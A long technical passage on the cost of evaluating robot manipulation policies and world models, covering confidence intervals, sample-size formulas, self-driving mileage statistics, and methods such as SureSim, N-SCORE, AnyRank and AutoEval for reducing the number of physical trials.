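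They acknowledge that this smaller version can establish little, and a simple calculation supports them. Their example pass mark for ranking is 75 percent of pairs in the right order. A model that ranked policies at random would pass about 17 percent of the time with three policies and 12 percent with five. Passing is therefore only modest evidence that a model is good, though the test can still catch a bad one.

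### The case for keeping cheap prediction scores

Critics of prediction scores have good evidence. Models with the same image error can differ widely in how well their results correlate with those on the real robot. Singh's fine-tuned models predicted better than the original, but the policies trained in them were mostly worse. Yu and colleagues still want researchers to report prediction scores as a diagnostic, but they think a good video score shouldn't make up for a model's failure to respond correctly to actions or to rank policies.

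The best argument for these scores is their precision. A few hours of recorded video contain many thousands of frames, and computing the error on them needs no robot, policy or judge. In the study by Scardecchia and Yang, latent prediction lowered the image error from 0.194 to 0.169, a difference of about 11 standard errors. It also raised the correlation with real success from 0.51 to 0.62, but that difference is less than one standard error if the two estimates are independent. A developer who tried twenty small changes to a world model could see which ones improved its predictions, but could hardly tell from the correlations which ones made it more accurate for evaluating policies.

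Prediction scores also help to find the cause of a low correlation. Separate errors for the arm and the object, like those in the WorldOracle benchmark, can show whether the arm moved wrongly, the object slipped wrongly or the judge misread the video. These scores are most useful when the test clips include failed grasps and unusual actions.

This suggests that developers can use prediction scores to discard weak versions of a model, then run policies in the few that remain. A model that can't predict a missed grasp in recorded data is unlikely to be reliable for evaluating grasping policies.

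## Why robustness in deployment is costly to measure

To check a world model's scores, engineers need success rates from a real robot, and a robot produces them one trial at a time.

### What one trial takes

Testing a policy takes the same labour as training it on hardware. Someone has to reset the scene, watch the arm and score each attempt. *AutoEval* points out that this person normally has to stay for the whole test. A weak policy can drive the arm into the table, which may damage the robot or disable a motor. If an object falls out of reach, the test stops until someone picks it up.

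According to *AutoEval*, comparing one policy, OpenVLA, with competing policies took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups at three institutions, and more than 100 hours of labour. That is about 2.4 minutes of labour per rollout. Trials during development probably made the total several times larger. Automating the resets and scoring, as AutoEval does, removes most of the labour, but each trial still occupies a robot.

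### How uncertain a success rate is

Suppose a policy succeeds in seven of ten trials. The usual exact 95 percent interval runs from the lowest true success rate that is reasonably compatible with this result to the highest. At the lower limit $p_L$, seven or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper limit $p_U$, seven or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

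If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is 35 to 93 percent, so it might fail anywhere from 7 to 65 percent of the time. With 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval is 60 to 79 percent, and with 700 in 1,000 it is 67 to 73 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials.

Tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*. That is rarely enough to compare two good policies. To tell success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, the number of trials per policy is roughly

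$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 80 and 90 percent, $n$ is about 200, and the 400 trials for the pair take 16 hours at OpenVLA's pace. Distinguishing 50 from 80 percent takes about 36 trials per policy, while distinguishing 80 from 85 percent takes about 900.

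If two policies have true success rates of 80 and 90 percent and each gets ten trials, the worse policy will score higher about 16 percent of the time and tie another 21 percent. A team that relied on such tests would often keep the worse policy.

Proving that failures are rare takes longer still. If a robot succeeds with probability $R$ on each attempt, it succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $R^n$. To show with confidence $C$ that its reliability is at least $R$, that probability must be no more than $1-C$:

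$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes $n = 299$ trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. The 1 percent target is also lenient, since at that rate a warehouse robot that makes 2,000 picks a day would fail 20 times a day.

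All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's later use. Trials run in one afternoon share the same light, table and camera position, so they are weaker evidence of how the robot will perform elsewhere than the confidence interval suggests.

### Conditions multiply

A deployed robot encounters different objects, starting positions, table heights, camera angles and lighting. Five levels of each factor give $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Testing each combination once would take 125 hours at OpenVLA's pace. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent in every combination would take at least 934,000 trials, or more than four years of continuous testing on one robot.

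Varying one factor at a time requires only 21 combinations, but it misses failures that depend on two factors together. A policy might succeed with a low table and with a side camera, yet fail with both because the gripper then hides the object from the camera.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui et al., 2026) covered just three factors thoroughly: 121 positions of the object on the table, three table heights and three camera viewpoints. This took more than 700 physical trials for each of three tasks, or 2,331 in total. The researchers needed the full results to test a way of choosing the most informative trials. They write that typical tests have fewer than 15 trials per task and vary only a few conditions. Earlier benchmarks help somewhat in choosing which conditions to vary, since they show that policies are usually more sensitive to the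 camera viewpoint and the starting positions than to lighting and background.

Averages hide poor performance in rare conditions, in tests as in domain randomization. Suppose a policy succeeds 98 percent of the time in ordinary kitchens, which make up 95 percent of its use, and 20 percent of the time in kitchens with dark, shiny worktops. Its average success rate is 94 percent. If each trial took place in a randomly chosen kitchen, a test of 15 trials would include no shiny worktops 46 percent of the time. The failures would also be concentrated in about one household in 20, where the robot would fail 80 percent of the time.

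Laboratory trials usually take place at one bench, where the operator tidies the scene before every attempt, rather than across a random sample of kitchens. In a factory, a dropped part may stay where it fell, and the next attempt starts from there. According to *AutoEval*, tests are also hard for other institutions to reproduce, even with the same objects and hardware, because policies are so sensitive to lighting and camera angles.

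Self-driving cars show how much conditions can differ between testing and deployment. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a fleet in San Francisco that began in areas where human drivers crash less than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and human drivers would be expected to crash over 30 percent more often on its mix of streets than in the county as a whole. Its early record therefore came from easier driving than it did after the launch.

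### How many miles show that a car is safe

Driving is the extreme case because its worst failures are so rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to cars, with each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 mph.

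Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate a rate to within 20 percent, and to show that a fleet is 20 percent better than human drivers. The table shows the miles needed, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than this rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
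| Estimate this rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20 percent lower, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second goal requires about 96 failures, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the count's square root and $(1.96/0.2)^2$ is 96. A safer fleet takes longer to measure because it has to drive further before 96 failures occur. The human benchmark also changes over time, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to, according to Scanlon and colleagues, 1.20 in 2024.

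A reply on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Engineers have good reason for some confidence before the car reaches the road, and test driving should be judged by how much it adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers think it 90 percent likely that a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts, and 10 percent likely that a hidden fault makes it fail once in 50. After 100 attempts without a failure, they can be 98 percent sure of the lower failure rate. If they had started at 50 percent, they would reach only 87 percent. Prior evidence can therefore replace some of the trials, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as that evidence. The reply concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove.

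When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock's warning that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95 percent reduction implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

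For injuries, Paddock's warning was too pessimistic, because the difference between human drivers and Waymo's cars turned out to be so large. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles and its cars about 7, a difference far larger than chance would explain. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a fleet has half the national injury rate takes only about 16 million miles, a tenth of the distance needed to show a 20 percent improvement.

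The warning still holds for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

Waymo calculates these figures itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The results for police-reportable crashes varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

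Deciding what counts as a failure also took judgement. For *Rise of the machines*, researchers read the description of each crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, they judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes would have been reported. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

### Why the bill comes back

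Waymo's record combines miles driven by many versions of its software, because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. The total is good evidence about the fleet over several years, but weaker evidence about the current version, which may have driven only a small share of those miles. Waymo therefore has to judge each new release by other tests before it carries passengers.

Robot developers have the same problem but can run far fewer trials. Snyder and colleagues point out that nobody can predict from first principles whether a new dataset, training method or network design will help, so each change has to be compared with a baseline policy. Twenty changes at 400 trials each come to 8,000 trials, or 320 hours at OpenVLA's pace. If none of the twenty made any difference, one would still pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level on average. Reusing old baseline results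 would halve the work, but the camera may have moved or the gripper worn down since those trials.

A new world model needs physical trials both to check its scores and to test the policies trained in it. A new gripper or camera can make both sets of results outdated. Training is also partly random, so a fair comparison of two world models would train several policies in each and test them all.

Because real-world testing is costly, developers use proxies, such as prediction error or success in a simulator or world model. With 10,000 rollouts in a world model, the standard error of a success rate is at most half a percentage point, but extra rollouts don't correct errors in the model. *AutoEval* found that the gap between the simulator SIMPLER and reality affected some policies more than others, which changed their ranking.

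### A careful test of large policies

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 physical trials, mainly to test whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. The team trained large policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared them with policies trained on those tasks from scratch.

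Each policy had 50 physical trials per task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. The 1,800 physical trials therefore covered 36 combinations of policy, task and condition. The evaluators didn't know which policy was running. For every starting arrangement, they ran all the policies in random order, so that a change in the light during the day would affect them all about equally. They put the objects back in the same places by laying a transparent image of the intended scene over the live camera view.

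The evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31 percent of cases and with 6.25 percent of the yes-or-no answers. Errors of this size matter little when policies succeed about half the time, but they are too large for measuring a 1 percent failure rate.

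Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned policies did better than those trained from scratch. On setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat one trained from scratch on all of them. Results for individual tasks were less clear. On five long tasks absent from the first stage of training, such as slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor, the difference in success rates was statistically significant for only two. With 50 trials per policy and success rates near 50 percent, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. When completed steps were counted instead of fully completed tasks, the difference was significant for four of the five.

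The good average also hid a serious failure in simulation, where the fine-tuned policy for turning a cup upside down never left its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. It didn't freeze like this when the team changed the conditions.

Even this test left some uncertainty, because its intervals describe only the particular policies tested and don't cover variation between training runs. After finishing the evaluations, the team also discovered that the first stage of training had scaled the data incorrectly. Retesting corrected policies to the same standard would take another 50 physical trials for every task and condition.

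## Estimating real performance from fewer physical trials

Thousands of rollouts in a world model or physics simulator give a precise average, but that average may be far from the robot's real performance. A few physical trials can show how large the error is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method for robot arms based on this idea. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements.

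### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Engineers first draw a large set of test conditions, such as an object and its position on the table, and simulate the policy in all of them. They then pick $n$ of these conditions at random and repeat them on the robot. If $f_i$ is the simulated score in condition $i$, $Y_i$ is the real score, and $N$ conditions have only a simulated score, the estimate of real performance is

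$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second, the rectifier, is the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 72 percent of the time in simulation and 58 percent on the robot. The rectifier is −14 points, so the estimate is 56 percent.

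The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased. Because the pairs are a random sample, the rectifier's expected value is the true success rate minus the simulated one, so adding the simulated rate leaves the true rate. If a simulator showed a success every time, the formula would return the average of the real trials. The pairing must be random because if engineers paired only the conditions that were easy to set up, the rectifier would not account for the simulator's errors in the others.

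### How much a simulator can save

SureSim gives the simulated scores full weight. *PPI++* (2023) instead multiplies them by the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate, which becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{n+N}\,c^2\right)$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same trials. Real trials alone would give an estimate with variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. Unlimited simulation multiplies both this variance and the number of real trials needed for a given precision by $1-c^2$.

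| Correlation between paired outcomes | Real trials needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

A correlation of 0.9 between predicted and real outcomes reduces the number of physical trials needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when each outcome is either a success or a failure, no other way of using the same predictions does better in large samples.

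The weight matters most for mediocre simulators. At full weight, a simulator whose scores vary as much as the real ones doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed if the correlation is 0.5, and below that it makes the estimate less precise than real trials alone. But choosing the weight from a few trials can make the estimate seem more precise than it is. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examines a version that uses the same small sample to choose the weight and calculate the uncertainty. In that version, the calculated variance is always lower than for real trials alone, even if the simulated outcomes are pure noise.

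Most papers on world models report a different correlation. Jeon and colleagues' 0.989, for example, is calculated from the average scores of eight policies, and averaging hides disagreements about single trials. *DreamFAR* reports 0.71 across six averages, from two policies on three tasks with 32 episodes each. Neither number can be used in the formula. 1X's figure is more useful because it covers single attempts, whose outcomes its model predicted correctly 71 percent of the time. If half the real attempts succeed and the model is wrong equally often on successes and failures, the paired correlation is 0.42 and the saving is at most 18 percent.

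Chance also limits the paired correlation. If a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time from every starting position, and only luck determines which attempts fail, even a perfect simulator can't predict the real failures, and $c$ is zero. A simulator helps only where some conditions are predictably harder than others. Badithela and colleagues reduced the noise in the simulated results by giving the policy the same random seed in simulation and in the real world, and by averaging 20 simulated attempts that started within a 2-centimetre square around each real starting position.

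Training a policy in a world model can lower the correlation between that policy's results in the model and in the real world. In an earlier example, the model predicted success for 30 percent of a policy's real failures, and training in the model raised this share to 80 percent while real success stayed at 50 percent. The paired correlation would fall from 0.73 to 0.33, and the greatest possible reduction in physical trials would fall from 54 to 11 percent. The correction would also grow from −15 to −40 points, so engineers need to run new paired trials after training rather than reuse the old policy's.

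*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a physical result consistent with this concern, from a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 paired trials, the policy's errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07 between simulation and reality, so using the simulator saved almost no physical trials. The study didn't test the policy before training, so the low correlation may have had another cause.

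They then used 40 of the 200 pairs to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This lowered the variance by 6 percent compared with using all 200 real trials alone. The paper says that matching this reduction without simulation would take 38 percent more real trials, but the variances it reports imply only about 6 percent more.

### Measured savings on robots and cars

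Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a Franka arm, about 120 objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and a physics simulator. Diffusion Policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90 percent confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. SureSim reached that width with over 25 percent fewer physical trials than real testing alone would have needed. The correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72, but it would probably have been lower with single attempts, because each object's real score was an average of five.

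The second policy was pi-0, fine-tuned on seven objects, with one real attempt per pair. Across four starting positions, the paired correlation was 0.59, and SureSim saved just over 20 percent of the trials. When Badithela and colleagues dropped the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim no longer saved any trials. The simulator had correctly predicted that the hardest position would be difficult, but not which objects would be difficult at the other three.

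With the best weight and unlimited simulation, these two correlations would allow savings of 52 and 35 percent. SureSim's full weighting and its use of intervals that stay valid in small samples probably explain part of the shortfall. The experiment also didn't strictly meet one of the method's assumptions, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library. If they were easier or harder than the real ones, the rectifier couldn't remove the resulting bias.

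The largest credible reduction in physical trials comes from driving. Luo, Yang and colleagues compared real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same scenes, and measured how close the car came to another vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a paired correlation of 0.995. Combining 138 real scenes with 781 additional simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real scenes. A reconstruction that starts from the recorded scene already contains much of what determines this distance, whereas a simulation of grasping has to model contact accurately.

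*MetaFine* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for fine manipulation, reports an even larger effect from very little data. Across three sets of 20 real trials, the success rate of pi-0.5 had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which the correction reduced to 2.6. But the simulator and the robot agreed on only 41 of the 60 outcomes, which gives a correlation of about 0.32. At that correlation, even the best weight should have reduced the standard deviation by only about 5 percent, so the rest of the reduction was probably due to chance.

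### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Engineers can also save trials by not fixing the number in advance. An ordinary statistical test produces too many false positives if they check the result after every trial and stop as soon as it is significant. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test, N-SCORE, that allows such checks.

The test keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. In round $t$, the new policy scores $r_{1,t}$ and the baseline scores $r_{0,t}$, both between 0 and 1, and the evidence becomes

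$$X_t = X_{t-1}\left[1 + \xi_t\,(r_{1,t} - r_{0,t})\right]$$

The setting $\xi_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how much one round can change the evidence, and the program chooses it using only the results of earlier rounds. At $\xi = 0.5$, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and the opposite result halves it. Engineers stop and declare the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20, which takes at least eight rounds at this setting.

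If the new policy is no better than the baseline, $X$ can't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20, giving a false positive, is then at most 5 percent, no matter how often $X$ is checked.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to the Toyota team's existing trials. When it scored partial progress, the test needed 598 simulated rollouts instead of 2,000, which is where the paper gets its headline reduction of up to 70 percent. On hardware, it needed 286 rollouts instead of 500, a reduction of 43 percent. An older general-purpose sequential test needed slightly fewer hardware rollouts, 260, while the best test that counted only complete successes needed 376.

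Part of the reduction in trials comes from using partial scores. For slicing an apple, partial scores separated the policies after 29 trials each, while success rates hadn't separated them after 50. But a policy that gets further on average doesn't necessarily finish more often, so engineers who care about finished tasks may still need the longer test. The reduction also depends on the size of the original batch, and comparing two nearly equal policies will take all the trials available, however many there are.

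### Ranking several policies

Seven policies make 21 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual error rate would probably produce at least one mistake. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the pairs, so each pair needs much stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed in two ways. Once a pair is decided, it reassigns that pair's share of the permitted error to the undecided pairs. It also favours trials of the policies whose undecided comparisons have the largest shares.

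This method needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction to rank four policies from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). The ranking can be incomplete, but the chance it contains any mistake stays below a limit chosen in advance, here 10 percent.

AnyRank can use a world model's scores to decide how to divide the permitted error at the start. Only physical trials count as evidence, so a bad model can't invalidate the ranking. In one test of six policies, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the real ones, and AnyRank needed about as many trials as it did without them. A good model helped only slightly. For towel folding, where the correlation was 0.89, the number of trials fell from 204 to 195.

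Ranking policies with similar performance still takes many trials. In a synthetic test with 20 policies and up to 5,000 trials per policy, AnyRank used about 57,000 trials and left 5 of the 190 pairs undecided.

### Choosing the next test condition

An average score gives little information about where a policy fails. Liao and colleagues tried to predict a policy's score at every combination of object position, table height and camera viewpoint. Their program starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the score, with an uncertainty, for each untested combination. It then picks the combination whose result should be most informative, adds that result to the data and repeats.

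With a budget of 100 trials, choosing conditions this way typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Liao and colleagues measured the saving by replaying their 2,331 recorded trials, so it doesn't account for the time an operator would spend moving the camera or table between conditions. Grouping trials by camera position would save some of that time but restrict the program's choices.

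The method works best when nearby conditions give similar results. In these tasks, changing the camera and the table height together lowered the score by about as much as the two separate drops combined, which makes untested combinations easier to predict. The method would more easily miss a failure that occurs only when both change. The selected trials are not a random sample, so engineers can't use their plain average as the success rate or put them into SureSim's rectifier without adjustment.

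### Automatic and shared testing

Besides using statistics to run fewer trials, researchers can automate trials to reduce the labour in each one. *AutoEval* fine-tunes a vision-language model on about 1,000 images to recognise success, and trains a second policy on about 100 demonstrations to reset the scene. Software restarts failed motors and calls a person if an object falls out of reach. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

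In a 24-hour run, one automated test station completed about 850 episodes with three human interventions. At that rate, the 400 trials needed to distinguish success rates of 80 and 90 percent would take about 11 hours. Across five tasks and six policies, the automated results had an average correlation of 0.942 with tests run by people. However, a check of 50 episodes found three wrongly recorded as successes, an error rate too high for measuring a failure rate of 1 percent. After about eight hours the motors overheated and scores drifted, so the operators now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

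AutoEval repeats a few fixed scenes under constant lighting. RoboArena adds variety by having people at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. Each evaluator runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress and says which did better. Each comparison earns the evaluator a credit, which they can use to have others test their own policy.

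Atreya and colleagues collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the ranking, they also had evaluators run the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, for 4,284 rollouts in all. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this full test more closely than a conventional evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 episodes per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full test used the same scenes and included the rollouts from the paired comparisons.

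A complete ranking can also look more certain than it is. With 1,200 trials of four policies, RoboArena's leaderboard method ranked a policy called PG-Diff above pi-0-FAST. AnyRank, using all the data, ranked pi-0-FAST higher. The leaderboard uses evaluators' preferences and AnyRank uses progress scores, so they measure slightly different things, but the leaderboard method did not indicate that the order was uncertain.

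### Conditions missing from the tests

All these methods estimate performance only in the kinds of conditions that engineers chose to test. In the earlier kitchen example, the policy usually failed in the few kitchens with dark, shiny worktops. If every physical trial takes place in an ordinary kitchen, more trials or a better simulator will only narrow the interval around the 98 percent success rate in ordinary kitchens. A world model can generate kitchens with shiny worktops, but without paired trials in such kitchens, nobody knows how much to correct its results.

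Rare failures cause a similar problem even when the test conditions are right. If a policy fails in 1 percent of attempts, 50 paired trials will include no failures 61 percent of the time, and engineers then can't tell whether the simulator predicts them. Luo, Yang and colleagues say their method estimates averages and that safety also requires separate tests of extreme outcomes and known failures. RoboArena's evaluators can bring in unfamiliar objects and rooms, but a robot meant for homes still needs trials there.
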